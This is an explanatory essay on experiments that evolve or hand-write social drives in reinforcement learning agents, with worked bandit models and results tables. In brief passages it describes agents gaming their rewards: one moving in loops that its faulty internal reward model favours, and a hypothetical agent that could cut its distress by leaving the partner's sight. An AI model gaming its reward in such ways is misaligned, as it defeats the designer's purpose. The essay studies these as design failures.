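Biologists have studied a similar limit for natural selection. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), Motoo Kimura pointed out that the "cost of natural selection", a count of selective deaths, is exactly the information gained when a gene variant takes over a population. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) prove more generally that the information gained per generation is at most proportional to the population size times the variation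 in fitness. When selection is so strong that only the carriers of a single new variant reproduce, a population of N gains log₂ N bits. Weak selection gains less information in total but far more per unit of fitness variation.

They also simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 genes under weak selection. Over many generations, the population accumulated about 88 bits of selected information, whereas picking the best of 40 once supplies at most 5.3 bits. Each gene held less than a tenth of a bit. An outer loop could presumably spread a tendency to help across a network's weights in the same way, so an experimenter who examined the weights one at a time might find nothing unusual.

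### When a fixed habit beats learning

Learning takes time, so when an outer loop scores whole lifetimes, the score depends on whether a behaviour is learned or inherited. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) worked out when learning is worth the time it takes. They used a two-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines.

The safe arm always pays 0. At the start of each life, the simulation draws the risky arm's average payout μ from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σₚ, and μ stays fixed for that life. Each pull of the risky arm pays μ plus random noise with standard deviation σₗ. The agent lives for T pulls.

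A large σₚ means individuals are born into very different worlds. A large σₗ makes each individual's world hard to learn about, which Lange and Sprekeler treat as a proxy for task complexity.

They assume that the agent first pulls the risky arm n times, then picks whichever arm looks better and stays with it. The best number of exploratory pulls is the n that maximises

−n + E[ (T − n) × μ × P(μ̂ > 0) ]

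The first term is the expected loss from exploring, since the risky arm loses 1 per pull on average across lives. After exploring, the agent estimates the risky arm's average payout as μ̂, a weighted average of the −1 it should expect before pulling and the mean of the payouts it has seen, with weights 1/σₚ² and n/σₗ². If μ̂ is positive, the agent uses its remaining T − n pulls on the risky arm. This happens with probability P(μ̂ > 0) when the true average is μ.

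Without noise, a single pull reveals μ, so there is no reason to explore more than once. The formula becomes

−1 + (T − 1) × E[max(μ, 0)]

An agent that never explores scores 0, so learning is worthwhile only if its expected score is positive. With σₚ = 0.5, the risky arm is better in only 2.3% of lives, and E[max(μ, 0)] is about 0.0042. Over 100 pulls, an agent that explores loses 1 on average on the first pull and gains about 0.42 (99 × 0.0042) on the rest, so it does worse than one that never explores.

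| σₚ | Lives in which the risky arm is better | Net value of exploring, T = 100 | Net value of exploring, T = 1,000 | Shortest life in which exploring pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | −0.58 | +3.2 | 237 pulls |
| 1 | 16% | +7.2 | +82 | 14 pulls |
| 2 | 31% | +38 | +394 | 4 pulls |

Given the same two arms and σₚ = 0.5, an agent that lives for 100 pulls should always choose the safe arm, while one that lives for 1,000 should try the risky arm first.

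Noise can make a fixed habit best even when worlds vary a lot. With σₚ = 2 and T = 100 as before, but σₗ = 20, an agent that knew μ at birth would earn about 40 on average. An agent that had to learn μ could spend all 100 pulls on the risky arm and its estimate would still have an error of about 2, which is as large as the typical variation between worlds. Under the formula, every plan that includes exploring now loses at least about 1, so the best agent never pulls the risky arm.

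Lange and Sprekeler's model predicts that evolution will hard-code behaviour in two cases. The first is the one people usually expect, where the behaviour works for nearly everyone, such as fleeing from predators. The second is more surprising: adapting would be very valuable, but an individual can't learn fast enough to benefit. The boundary between hard-coding and learning is sharp, and as T grows, learning is favoured for more combinations of σₚ and σₗ. The boundary's exact position depends on the assumption of a fixed exploration phase, since an agent that could stop after one terrible payout would lose less by exploring.

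Whether selection favours learning also depends on which part of life counts. The objective in Beck and colleagues' survey can leave a set number of early episodes out of the score. If the first pull in the noiseless bandit doesn't count, exploring with σₚ = 0.5 and T = 100 is worth +0.42 instead of −0.58, so selection favours learning. A protected childhood can therefore favour learning in the same way a longer life does.

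### Networks that learn not to learn

The formula gives the best possible behaviour, but an actual search might not find it. To check, Lange and Sprekeler trained recurrent neural networks using a method called RL², short for "fast RL via slow RL". A recurrent network has a memory, an internal state that carries information from one step to the next. During a lifetime, only this memory changes and the weights stay fixed. Between lifetimes, an outer loop adjusts the weights, using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, to increase the reward collected over a whole life.

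At every step, the network receives its previous action, the reward that followed and a time signal. It needs the reward as an input because it has no other evidence of whether the risky arm is good in this life. If training goes well, the network keeps track of this evidence in its memory. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2020) describes results showing that such networks can come close to the best possible Bayesian updating, given enough training.

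RL² merges w₀ and ℓ in the behaviour equation. The same weights determine a newborn agent's behaviour and how experience changes it, so the outer loop can turn an agent that learns into one with fixed habits without changing the architecture.

Lange and Sprekeler trained these networks across a grid of values of σₚ and σₗ, then tested each one on bandits whose risky arm had a true mean of −1 and counted how often it pulled that arm. The results closely followed the theory. Networks in one region of the grid explored and then settled on an arm, while those in the other chose the safe arm from the start, even in test lives where the risky arm was better. The boundary between the regions moved with lifetime roughly as predicted.

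The networks' internal activity also differed. In a network that had learned to learn, the memory settled into one of two states, depending on which arm was better, whereas in a network with a fixed habit it always settled into the same state.

Near the boundary, the outcome depended on a network's random starting conditions. Lange and Sprekeler chose settings at which learning was slightly better in theory and trained 1,000 networks that differed only in those conditions. Some networks never pulled the risky arm, while the rest explored by varying amounts and learned. Both strategies were local optima, meaning that small changes to either lowered the score. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks adopted a similar strategy.

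The average of those 1,000 networks would be a moderately curious agent, which fits neither class well. Someone who trained only one network could have concluded either that selection produces learners or that it produces fixed habits.

An outer loop can also get stuck on a fixed habit even when learning would earn much more reward. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, trained RL² on a bandit with one arm that always gave a reward of 0.5 and other arms that averaged 0, though some were better than the guaranteed arm. In four of five training runs, the network pulled only the guaranteed arm and collected 50 over 100 pulls. Their own method, which trains one policy to explore and another to use what the agent has found, averaged 127.7.

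The proposed explanation for the failure is the order in which skills develop. Early in training, the network can't yet make use of a good arm, so exploring only lowers its reward. The outer loop therefore trains it to stop exploring, and it never gets the experience it needs to learn to exploit a discovery. RL² did well when the guaranteed payout was reduced to 0. So a fixed habit produced by an outer loop isn't necessarily the best solution.

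### Short lives favour built-in behaviour

Lange and Sprekeler also tested the effect of lifetime length in a small grid world with three hidden rewards. The smallest was always in the same place. The medium one could be in any of five places and the largest in any of eleven places further away, and both moved between lives. After reaching a reward, the agent returned to its starting corner and could set out again.

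Networks trained on short lives always walked straight to the small reward. Those trained on longer lives first searched for the medium reward, and those trained on still longer lives searched for the large one. After finding the large reward, they returned to it by a shorter route, then switched to the small, nearby reward when too little time remained for another trip. The strategies transferred poorly to lifetimes of other lengths, and performance fell as the difference between the test and training lifetimes grew.

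This is a problem for testing innate rewards with simulated evolution, because short lives make the search computationally practical. In the noiseless bandit with σₚ = 0.5, selection favours learning when lives last 1,000 pulls but a fixed habit when they last 100. If the evolved agents help each other from birth, their short lives may be the reason. The effect depends on how long a life is relative to the time learning takes, so 100 steps could be plenty for learning where food is but far too few for learning which companions return favours.

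Short runs can distort the learning rule too. Wu, Ren and Liao (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, used an outer loop to tune the learning rate of neural networks, scoring each setting after a short stretch of training. Even when that stretch was 100 steps, the loop chose learning rates several orders of magnitude too small. Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found a related effect when they searched for learning rules that took as an input how much of the agent's life had passed. A search that scored whole lifetimes found rules that changed over the agent's life to balance exploring against exploiting, but a gradient method that optimized over only a few updates did not.

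Longer lives don't guarantee learning, because stable surroundings also favour built-in behaviour. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) studied two ways a transformer can solve a task. It can store the answer in its weights during training, which they compare to genetic evolution, or work the answer out from examples in its prompt, which they compare to adaptation within a lifetime. The models mostly stored the answer when the task stayed the same throughout training, and relied on the prompt when the task kept changing and the examples were reliable.

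But one task, labelling handwritten characters, was an exception. When the examples in the prompt were perfectly reliable, the models kept using them even though the labels never changed. Memorising the labels would have worked equally well, but learning 1,623 of them was much harder than copying one from the prompt. In a related experiment with slightly less reliable examples, cutting the set to 100 characters made the models rely on their weights first. So when two solutions score about the same, models can end up using the one that is easier to learn. With somewhat unreliable examples and fixed labels, the models began by using the prompt and later stored the answers in their weights. Ku and colleagues liken this change to genetic assimilation, in which behaviour that ancestors had to learn comes to be present at birth, though they don't claim that the underlying mechanisms are the same.

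### Reward as an input

The bandit model helps explain when an outer loop will produce learners, but it can't show whether the loop would produce an innate social drive. Lange and Sprekeler's outer loop tunes a network that receives reward as an input. The experimenters define that reward, and the outer loop selects for more of it, so reward and fitness are the same quantity. A network can come to ignore the reward, as networks with fixed habits do, but the search can't change what counts as rewarding.

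Suppose the search could also give agents an innate dislike of the risky arm, together with a learner that starts from scratch. A newborn that chooses at random would have to pull the risky arm at least once before it could learn anything from the dislike, and it would lose about 1 with each pull. An agent that inherits a habit of choosing the safe arm avoids that loss. So if the safe arm is nearly always better and the whole life counts, the inherited habit does better than the innate dislike.

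A drive would be more useful if the right action differed from one life to the next. If companions get into a different kind of trouble in each life, no fixed set of movements will rescue them, but a reward for ending their distress could still teach an agent what to do. Even then, an outer loop might produce a network that inherits a routine of trying things until the crying stops. That network would use the crying as information and wouldn't need a separate reward for ending it.

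Whether selection produces drives therefore depends partly on what else the experimenter lets it change. Researchers who use the optimal reward framework avoid this competition between drives and other traits by letting the search change only the reward.

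## Experiments with a hand-written social drive and no selection

Experimenters can also avoid building helpfulness into a learner through selection by not running any selection. They write the drive by hand, let an untrained agent learn from it, and compare that agent with one that lacks the drive.

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) ran this kind of test on agents that have to keep themselves fed. They asked whether an agent will help when it can see that another is hungry, or only when the other's hunger also disturbs it.

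### Seeing hunger and being disturbed by it

The agents learn by homeostatic reinforcement learning. Each has an energy level with a set point, and its drive, D, measures how far its energy is from where it should be. The reward is the fall in the drive from one step to the next, multiplied by a constant β:

reward = β × (D before − D after)

The agent therefore gets a positive reward for eating when it is hungry and a negative reward for getting hungrier. If its drive stays the same, it gets no reward, whether it is comfortable or starving.

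The first task imitates Frans de Waal's experiments with capuchin monkeys, in which a monkey with food shared it through a mesh with one that had none. At each step, one agent, the Possessor, either eats or passes food to the other, the Partner. The Partner cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. If it is high, it has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step, and it then stays low until the agent eats. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends and the task restarts.

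Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor:

| Condition | Sees the Partner's energy | Partner's hunger counts in its own drive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes |

In the last two conditions, the Possessor's drive is its own plus half the Partner's:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner

The agents learned through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, using a small network with a memory, and each condition was repeated 20 times. Without coupling, the Possessor rarely passed food and episodes stayed short, even when it could see that the Partner was hungry. With coupling, it learned to keep both agents fed. A coupled Possessor that couldn't see the Partner's energy passed food very often, whether or not the Partner needed it, while one that could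 see the Partner's energy passed food more selectively, when that energy was low.

The failure of cognitive empathy is unsurprising, because nothing in that Possessor's reward depends on the Partner. Yoshida and Man point out that passing food always carries a risk of going hungry, so an uncoupled Possessor does best by eating at every step, whatever it knows.

The success of coupling is nearly as predictable. On their scale, an agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. If the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low, passing food is certain to remove the Partner's hunger and gives the Possessor a 10% chance of becoming hungry. Over a single step, passing is therefore the better choice at any coupling weight above 0.1, and they used 0.5. So the first task mostly confirms that a learner can find the policy that is already better by this calculation.

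In the second task, that policy is harder to find. The agents live in a five-position corridor, with food at the right end and the Partner stuck at the left. To help, the Possessor has to pick up food, carry it four positions and pass it over. An agent choosing at random would produce those six actions in a row about once in 15,600 attempts, though longer sequences also work. The Partner loses 0.003 energy a step and a meal restores 0.1, so it needs to eat about every 33 steps. A round trip takes ten steps and the Possessor can feed itself in two, so it has plenty of time for both. Coupled agents learned to make the deliveries during a million steps of training, and uncoupled agents did not.

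The third task puts both agents in an open field where either can help the other. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move, and at every step each agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that drops it to that level. It dies at −1, so its partner has about 300 steps to bring food. Again, only agents with coupling learned to help. In one example, an agent collected a food pellet and brought it to its immobile partner, which could then move again.

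In all three tasks the episode ends when either agent starves, but with this reward that gives a selfish agent no reason to keep its partner alive. The agent receives no reward after the episode ends, and none while its drive stays constant, so for a well-fed agent the partner's death is equivalent to staying well fed forever.

The rule does cause a different problem in the field. A selfish agent there could have a good reason to save its partner, since it may need rescuing after its next accident, but the episode ends if the partner starves, so the agent never has to live without a rescuer. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, inferred from the same three tasks that helping requires some motivation beyond an agent's own homeostasis. That conclusion seems too strong, since none of the tasks gives a selfish agent much chance to benefit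 from helping, and in the first two the Partner can't return a favour.

These agents also didn't strictly live a single life, because the network keeps what it has learned when an episode ends. A Possessor that never fed its Partner would go through roughly 3,000 episodes in a million steps, and could learn from its companion's death each time, which no animal can do.

Lange and Sprekeler's networks also learned to learn by having their weights trained over many episodes while their memory adapted within each one. Yoshida (2025) hypothesised in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* that agents with homeostatic rewards can acquire the same ability. If they do, ordinary training partly serves as an outer loop. But nobody selected among the agents, and the drive stayed as Yoshida and Man wrote it.

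### Reading another agent's hunger

In the experiments so far, the Possessor's reward has used the Partner's true energy directly. Byrnes's Sympathy Reward has no such access and relies on a predictor that learns from the agent's own feelings. Yoshida and Man built a simple version of this predictor. Each agent displays an "expression", five numbers that a fixed random network computes from its energy. The network is identical in both agents. The Possessor has access to its own energy and expression, so it can train a decoder to recover the energy from the expression. It then applies this decoder to the Partner's expression and uses the estimated energy in the coupling formula.

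The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived in the corridor, with 95% confidence intervals over 20 runs.

| What the Possessor has | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sees the expression, no coupling | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Sees the decoded energy, no coupling | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupling, sees the expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
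| Coupling, sees the decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A Partner that starts at its set point and never eats dies after about 333 steps, so the uncoupled Possessors hardly fed their Partners. Both agents survived six to eight times as long with coupling and a trained decoder.

In the right-hand column, the decoder is untrained and its readings are meaningless, yet the coupled agents still did far better than the uncoupled ones. Yoshida and Man hadn't expected this. Because they didn't see it in the first task, they suggest it may be related to energy being continuous in the corridor, but they leave the question open. The reward may work without accurate readings. If a random decoder's output happens to grow as the Partner gets hungrier, delivering food still reduces it. In other runs the output would shrink as the Partner got hungrier, which would fit the very wide intervals.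 If this is right, an agent can learn to help without a correct estimate of how its partner feels.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes calls the difficulty of connecting innate drives to learned concepts a "symbol grounding problem". The case the decoder solves is easy because both agents turn energy into expressions in exactly the same way, and the program specifies for the Possessor which expression belongs to the Partner.

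Identifying the other agent is a separate problem. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, used a trained agent's own network as a guide to what agents look like. In a small grid world, their system learned to imitate a second agent from observation alone, despite a decoy that moved at random. The system has no drive to help the agents it identifies, so none of these experiments has yet combined identification with such a drive.

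### The same drive in an agent that only plans

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt Yoshida and Man's contrast in a controller small enough to inspect completely. An agent's distress is the amount by which its energy falls short of a set point, or zero if there is no shortfall. The helper acts on coupled distress:

coupled distress = own distress + λ × partner's distress

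Before acting, the agent predicts how different sequences of actions would affect its own internal state and picks the sequence with the best score. The score combines four quantities with weights that Sanyal set by hand: valence (roughly, how good the agent feels) at +2.0, arousal at −1.2, a signal that persists over time at −0.8, and coupled distress at −0.4.

This controller already has a model of what its actions will do and doesn't learn, so it has no random starting weights or early period of incompetence. Sanyal's experiments therefore test how the drive affects the choices of an agent that understands its situation. They can't show whether a newborn would ever discover helping, or what else it might learn from the same drive.

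In the simplest task, the Possessor has an energy of 0.55, the Partner has 0.20, and there is one item of food. In the exact solution, the Possessor switches from eating to passing when λ reaches about 0.91. If it eats, the Possessor ends at 0.79 and the Partner at 0.19. If it passes, they end at 0.54 and 0.44, so passing leaves the Possessor 0.25 lower and the Partner 0.25 higher than eating does.

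Sanyal also breaks down the score at λ = 0.95, where passing scores only 0.077 higher than eating. The valence and distress terms still favour eating, and passing scores higher only because of the arousal term. By those figures, cutting the weight on arousal by 40% would make the agent eat again. The threshold of 0.91 therefore depends on this scoring rule and starting state, and does not measure how much sympathy helping requires in general. In Yoshida and Man's food task, the corresponding one-step threshold is about 0.1.

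In a longer task, the Possessor starts in the middle of a corridor with food at one end, the Partner at the other and a hazard between them. It has 18 steps and plans ten ahead. An uncoupled Possessor fetches the food, eats it and then idles, even if it has access to the Partner's energy. A coupled one carries the food across and passes it over at step 9. The Partner ends with an energy of 0.27 instead of 0.02, and the Possessor with 0.605 instead of 0.745. Sanyal counts any rise above the Partner's starting energy as a rescue, so a rescued Partner may still be low on energy. The task has no randomness, so his runs with 64 random seeds gave identical results and amount to one observation per condition.

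Sanyal's design is close to adding a bonus for the partner's welfare to the score. Coupled distress is one of the four scored quantities, so each unit of the partner's distress directly lowers the score by 0.4 × λ. Sanyal stresses that he added no such bonus and that the partner's distress first has to enter the agent's own regulation. The distress does also have indirect effects through the agent's valence and arousal, which a plain bonus would lack. For the purpose of testing innate rewards, both designs give the agent a social drive.

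The most useful experiments use lesions, which deliberately damage one part of the controller. A sham lesion, which leaves the coupling intact, did not affect helping. Switching the coupling off eliminated helping in both tasks, and in the corridor the Partner's final energy fell back to 0.02. This result was inevitable, because the lesion turns the agent into the uncoupled one.

Sanyal's third lesion fed the agent an incorrect value for the Partner's energy, which also abolished helping. This result is more informative because the agent still received a distress signal through the same channel. Helping therefore required a signal that tracked the Partner, not just extra distress. Yoshida and Man's results with untrained decoders seem to conflict with this, probably because their agents could learn which actions reduce a distorted but consistent signal, while Sanyal's planner cannot.

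He also varied the coupling strength λ from 0 to 1 under three metabolic loads, which changed the energy costs of living and moving and the value of food. Under low load, the agent helped at every tested λ from 0.25 upwards. Under medium and high load, it did not help at any tested λ. Sanyal describes this as a limit on what is feasible. There may have been no way to get food to the Partner in time, but it is also possible that there was a way and the planner scored it below some other plan. Checking whether any sequence of actions could save the Partner would separate these explanations.

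### When the reward stops

Switching off a drive changes a planner's behaviour at once, because the planner checks its score before every action. A trained learner may keep helping for a while out of habit, which changes only with further learning. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) studied what a learner keeps after a social reward ends.

The reward comes from a caregiver, which makes it closer to Approval Reward than to sympathy. An agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid with obstacles. Each step forward reduces its reward by 0.045, and the caregiver gives it 0.4 when it reaches a green square. An ordinary PPO agent learned to do this over 6,000 episodes. When the caregiver left, its performance quickly fell to zero. This is optimal under its reward, because without the caregiver each step forward lowers the total and nothing raises it.

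Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave another agent an internal model that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards. After the caregiver left, the agent used the model's predictions as its reward and still performed as well as an agent whose caregiver had stayed. Agents that had grown up with one obstacle also later improved in grids with five, with no reward except the model's predictions and the small penalty for moving.

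In a social version, a boulder blocks another agent's path to its goal. The caregiver rewards the learner only when the other agent reaches the goal, so the learner has to pick up and move the boulder. After 2,400 episodes, the caregiver left. The ordinary agent stopped helping, while the agent with the internal model kept helping in layouts it hadn't seen.

The designers gave this agent a liking for the caregiver's rewards and a mechanism for internalising them. It learned to help because the caregiver rewarded helping, and the caregiver could presumably have rewarded it for getting in the way instead. An approval drive of this kind could therefore produce quite different adults depending on who raised them.

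The result also depends on how the program handles the caregiver's absence. The program signals to the agent when the caregiver is absent and switches it to the internal reward. The model learns only from rewards given while the caregiver is present. If it kept training after the caregiver left, when no rewards arrive, it would probably learn to predict no reward for any action.

Internalisation can also go wrong. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the model on a twelfth of the data, the agent reached the goal less often after the caregiver left, even though its internal reward rose. In one case, it had learned to move in loops because its faulty model rewarded them.

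These results complicate lesion experiments on agents that learn. An experimenter who deletes a social reward from a trained agent and tests the agent immediately may see no change and wrongly conclude that the reward never mattered.

### Aintelope

Three volunteers in Hamburg started a project called aintelope in June 2022 to simulate the kind of innate social drives that Byrnes proposes. They collected more than 60 candidate instincts from neuroscience and other sources, and built a toy world with a simple reinforcement learning agent. They hoped to show that a few instincts can produce complex behaviour and shorten training, and that groups of such agents might develop something like altruism or honesty. By early 2024 the team had grown, found some funding and worked on agents with several instincts at once. It had not reported any agents that became altruistic or honest this way, and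 it doesn't seem to have done so since.

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) describes the project's main published product, a set of tests in small grid worlds. Pihlakas developed them with other members of the project, partly with funding that came through it. Most give a lone agent a task such as avoiding danger, leaving enough food to regrow, or balancing food and water. One, called Food Sharing, has two agents and a single food tile that only one can use at a time. Its hand-written score credits an agent each time it lets the other eat, and also includes terms for the agent's own food, hunger and movement.

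Pihlakas trained several standard learners for about a million steps each, in 100 trials. When the layout changed between episodes, their average scores on Food Sharing ranged from about −90 to −82. A random agent scored −87, and an agent following hand-written rules scored 41.5. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model that received no training beyond the examples in its prompt, scored 11 in a single trial. With a fixed layout, two of the learners improved to about −4 and −6, still far below the rule-following agent's 48.5.

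The hand-written rules show that a good score was possible, so the task itself doesn't explain the learners' failure. But the failure is very little evidence against social drives. In the changing layouts, the same learners scored about −91, no better than acting at random, on a test in which a lone agent only has to keep its food level within limits. Testing agents that haven't learned to feed themselves properly can't show much about whether a cooperation bonus teaches sharing. The total score also mixes cooperation with hunger and movement, so it doesn't show how much sharing took place.

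One of aintelope's founders, Gunnar Zarncke, has since worked on how to detect agents, a problem that simulations of social drives usually skip. Kuhn and colleagues cite his 2025 paper as one of the few earlier attempts to find agents and infer their policies at the same time.

### From a simulated drive to a human one

Quite different rewards led to helping in these experiments. Yoshida and Man's agents fed a partner because its hunger disturbed them, while Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's moved boulders because a caregiver had rewarded them for it. Each reward was sufficient in its own world, so researchers can't tell from a simulated agent's helping which drive humans have, if they have either. Some social behaviour may need no social drive, since artificial fish with only a curiosity reward have learned to group together. To choose between the possible drives, researchers need evidence from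 actual brains, or from situations in which the drives would lead to different behaviour. For example, an agent that is distressed by another's distress should learn to help even if nobody has praised it for helping.

The results also might not hold in larger worlds, because these agents have so few options. Yoshida and Man's Possessor can't look away from the Partner or discount its hunger, because that hunger enters the Possessor's reward at every step. A more capable agent in a richer world might find easier ways to lower its coupled distress than delivering food, much as the looping agent found an easier way to satisfy its internal model.

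A small change to Yoshida and Man's corridor would test this. They could add a room from which the Possessor can't perceive the Partner, and make the coupling work only while the Possessor can perceive the Partner. Their reward function would then immediately reward the Possessor for entering that room while the Partner was hungry, because the coupled drive would drop. The Possessor would have to learn whether to feed the Partner or leave.

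## Experiments in which selection tunes only the reward

Yoshida and Man set by hand how much a partner's hunger counted in an agent's own drive. An outer loop of selection can set that weight instead, while each agent still has to learn its behaviour. If only the reward passes from one life to the next, inherited habits can't explain what later agents do.

### The optimal reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this idea a formal definition. The optimal reward is the one whose learner achieves the highest average fitness:

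r* = the r in C that maximises E[ fitness(h) ]

C is the set of candidate rewards, and h is the history of a whole life in which a particular learner uses reward r in a world drawn from a range of worlds.

One candidate is fitness itself, which gives the agent a reward whenever its fitness rises. As long as C includes this candidate, the optimal reward does at least as well.

In the first experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives for 75,000 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every step on which it isn't hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. They scored 3,240 candidate rewards, and the best one penalised thirst. On each step when the agent was hungry, it received −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't.

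Performance peaked when the penalty for thirst was 0.04, and only a narrow range around that value beat the best reward that ignored thirst. Some rewards made agents drink so much that they didn't eat often enough. Someone who wrote a thirst penalty by hand could easily have failed by choosing the wrong size.

### A bird that looks for worms

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), by the same three researchers and Jonathan Sorg, describes a simulated bird that lives for 10,000 steps in a grid of three short, dead-end corridors. One corridor has a worm at its end, which the bird can't see until it gets there. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten.

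The bird learns a model of its world by counting what has followed each action in each situation, and it plans with this model at every step. The model has no record of which corridors the bird has checked recently. The candidate rewards had two terms:

reward = β₁ × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation, so the second term rewards the bird for actions it hasn't taken recently in that situation.

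| Reward | β₁ | β₂ | Average worms eaten per life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitness itself | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did much worse than the one that moved at random. Its model predicts food where it has eaten before, but the next worm is always somewhere else, so the bird gets stuck. With the best reward, the model is still wrong, but the bird keeps searching because most of its reward comes from variety.

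Variety improves fitness only indirectly, by helping a learner that can't remember where it has looked. In a longer version of the experiment, an agent that did remember ate about 55% more worms per step than the bird with the best reward.

### The best reward for one learner

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested whether the best reward depends on the learner's limits. They let the bird see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. They then searched for the best reward at each planning depth from 0 to 9.

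At depth 0 the bird didn't plan, so no reward could help. Between depths 0 and 8, the extra reward for variety helped a lot, in some cases at least as much as two more steps of planning. At depth 8 and above, the bird could always plan a route to the worm, and no reward did better than the plain reward for eating. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would never need a reward that differs from its designer's objective.

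The same could happen with a social reward. Suppose an agent gives a companion 1 unit of food now and gets 3 units back ten steps later. If the agent plans only five steps ahead, its plans include the loss but not the return, so a search would favour a bonus of more than 1 for feeding others. An agent that plans 15 steps ahead feeds its companion without any bonus. The two agents behave identically until their companions stop returning food, after which only the one with the bonus keeps giving. So searches using the same fitness score could produce something like sympathy in an agent that plans five steps ahead but not in one that plans 15.

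Lifespan matters for a similar reason. Singh and colleagues point out that a suitable learner with enough time in a stable world could learn the best behaviour from fitness-based reward alone. Other rewards help partly because lives are too short to learn it that way.

The value estimates an agent starts life with can also affect how well a reward works. The agents in the food-and-water world started with estimates close to zero. A small penalty for being hungry made every action they had tried look worse than the ones they hadn't, so they explored. Among rewards that were positive for eating and zero otherwise, even the best did very poorly, probably because it lacked this effect. Agents with lower initial estimates would presumably have needed a different penalty. Singh and colleagues also scored each of these rewards at the learning rate and exploration rate that suited it best, so the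 reward wasn't quite the only thing they tuned in this experiment.

An evolved reward isn't always so specific. Sorg and colleagues found the best rewards for the same learner in two different worlds, one with a dark room and one with a strong fan, and both rewards still worked well when swapped. In another task, swinging a jointed arm above a line, the researchers varied the resolution of the learner's value estimates. Roughly the same reward was best at every resolution they tried, although it didn't help at the coarsest one.

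But a careless search can fit a reward to one particular starting agent. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, evolved 15 numbers that set how strongly agents were rewarded, at different stages of training, for causing changes, for novelty and for being near the goal. Every agent learned from scratch, but during the search all of them used the same random seed, which fixes the starting weights and other chance events. He then tested each winning reward on ten seeds.

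In one task, agents given the rewards found by two of the four search methods scored zero on seven of the ten seeds and averaged 0.266. Agents given only the task reward averaged 0.871, and those given a third method's reward averaged 0.902. The two low-scoring methods had found equivalent rewards, so their results are closer to one failure than two. Scoring each candidate reward on several random newborns during the search would make this kind of failure less likely.

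### Evolving an interest in other players' apples

The best reward is harder to define when several agents learn together. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) points out that each agent is part of the others' environment. As the others learn, the reward that would serve an agent best changes, and the evolution of rewards has no clear end point.

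The best-known attempt to evolve a social reward in such a setting is DeepMind's *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019). It used two games in which five players collect apples for 1,000 steps. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples and stop growing once an area is bare, so players who pick as fast as they can ruin the orchard. Players can also fine each other. The player who imposes a fine loses 1 point, and the player who is fined loses 50.

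Each player's reward is its own score plus an extra term, u, which a very small neural network computes:

u = v₁ × max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ × max(0, w₂·f + b₂)

The list f holds a running total of the recent score of each of the five players. The total fades by 2.5% a step, so an apple loses half its weight in about 27 steps. Each of the network's two units takes a weighted sum of these totals and outputs zero if the result is negative. The signs of v₁ and v₂ determine whether each unit's output is pleasant or unpleasant. The network's 14 adjustable numbers are the genotype, the part that evolution changes. Like Yoshida and Man's first agents, the players get accurate information about each other directly from the program.

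A population of 50 agents plays in 500 parallel games, and each agent's policy network learns from its total reward after every stretch of play. Evolution, the outer loop, is slower. After a trial period of four million steps, it starts to replace low-scoring networks with altered copies of high-scoring ones. Fitness is a moving average of apples minus fines and does not include u.

Wang and colleagues also matched players either at random or by recent cooperativeness, so that cooperators played with cooperators. They either gave each agent its own reward network, which evolved according to that agent's score, or gave all five players in a game the same network, which evolved according to the group's total score.

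| Reward network | Matching | Group score in Cleanup | Group score in Harvest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | By cooperativeness | No better | No better |
| One per agent | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| One per agent | By cooperativeness | Very high | Very high |
| Shared by the group | Random | Very high | Very high |

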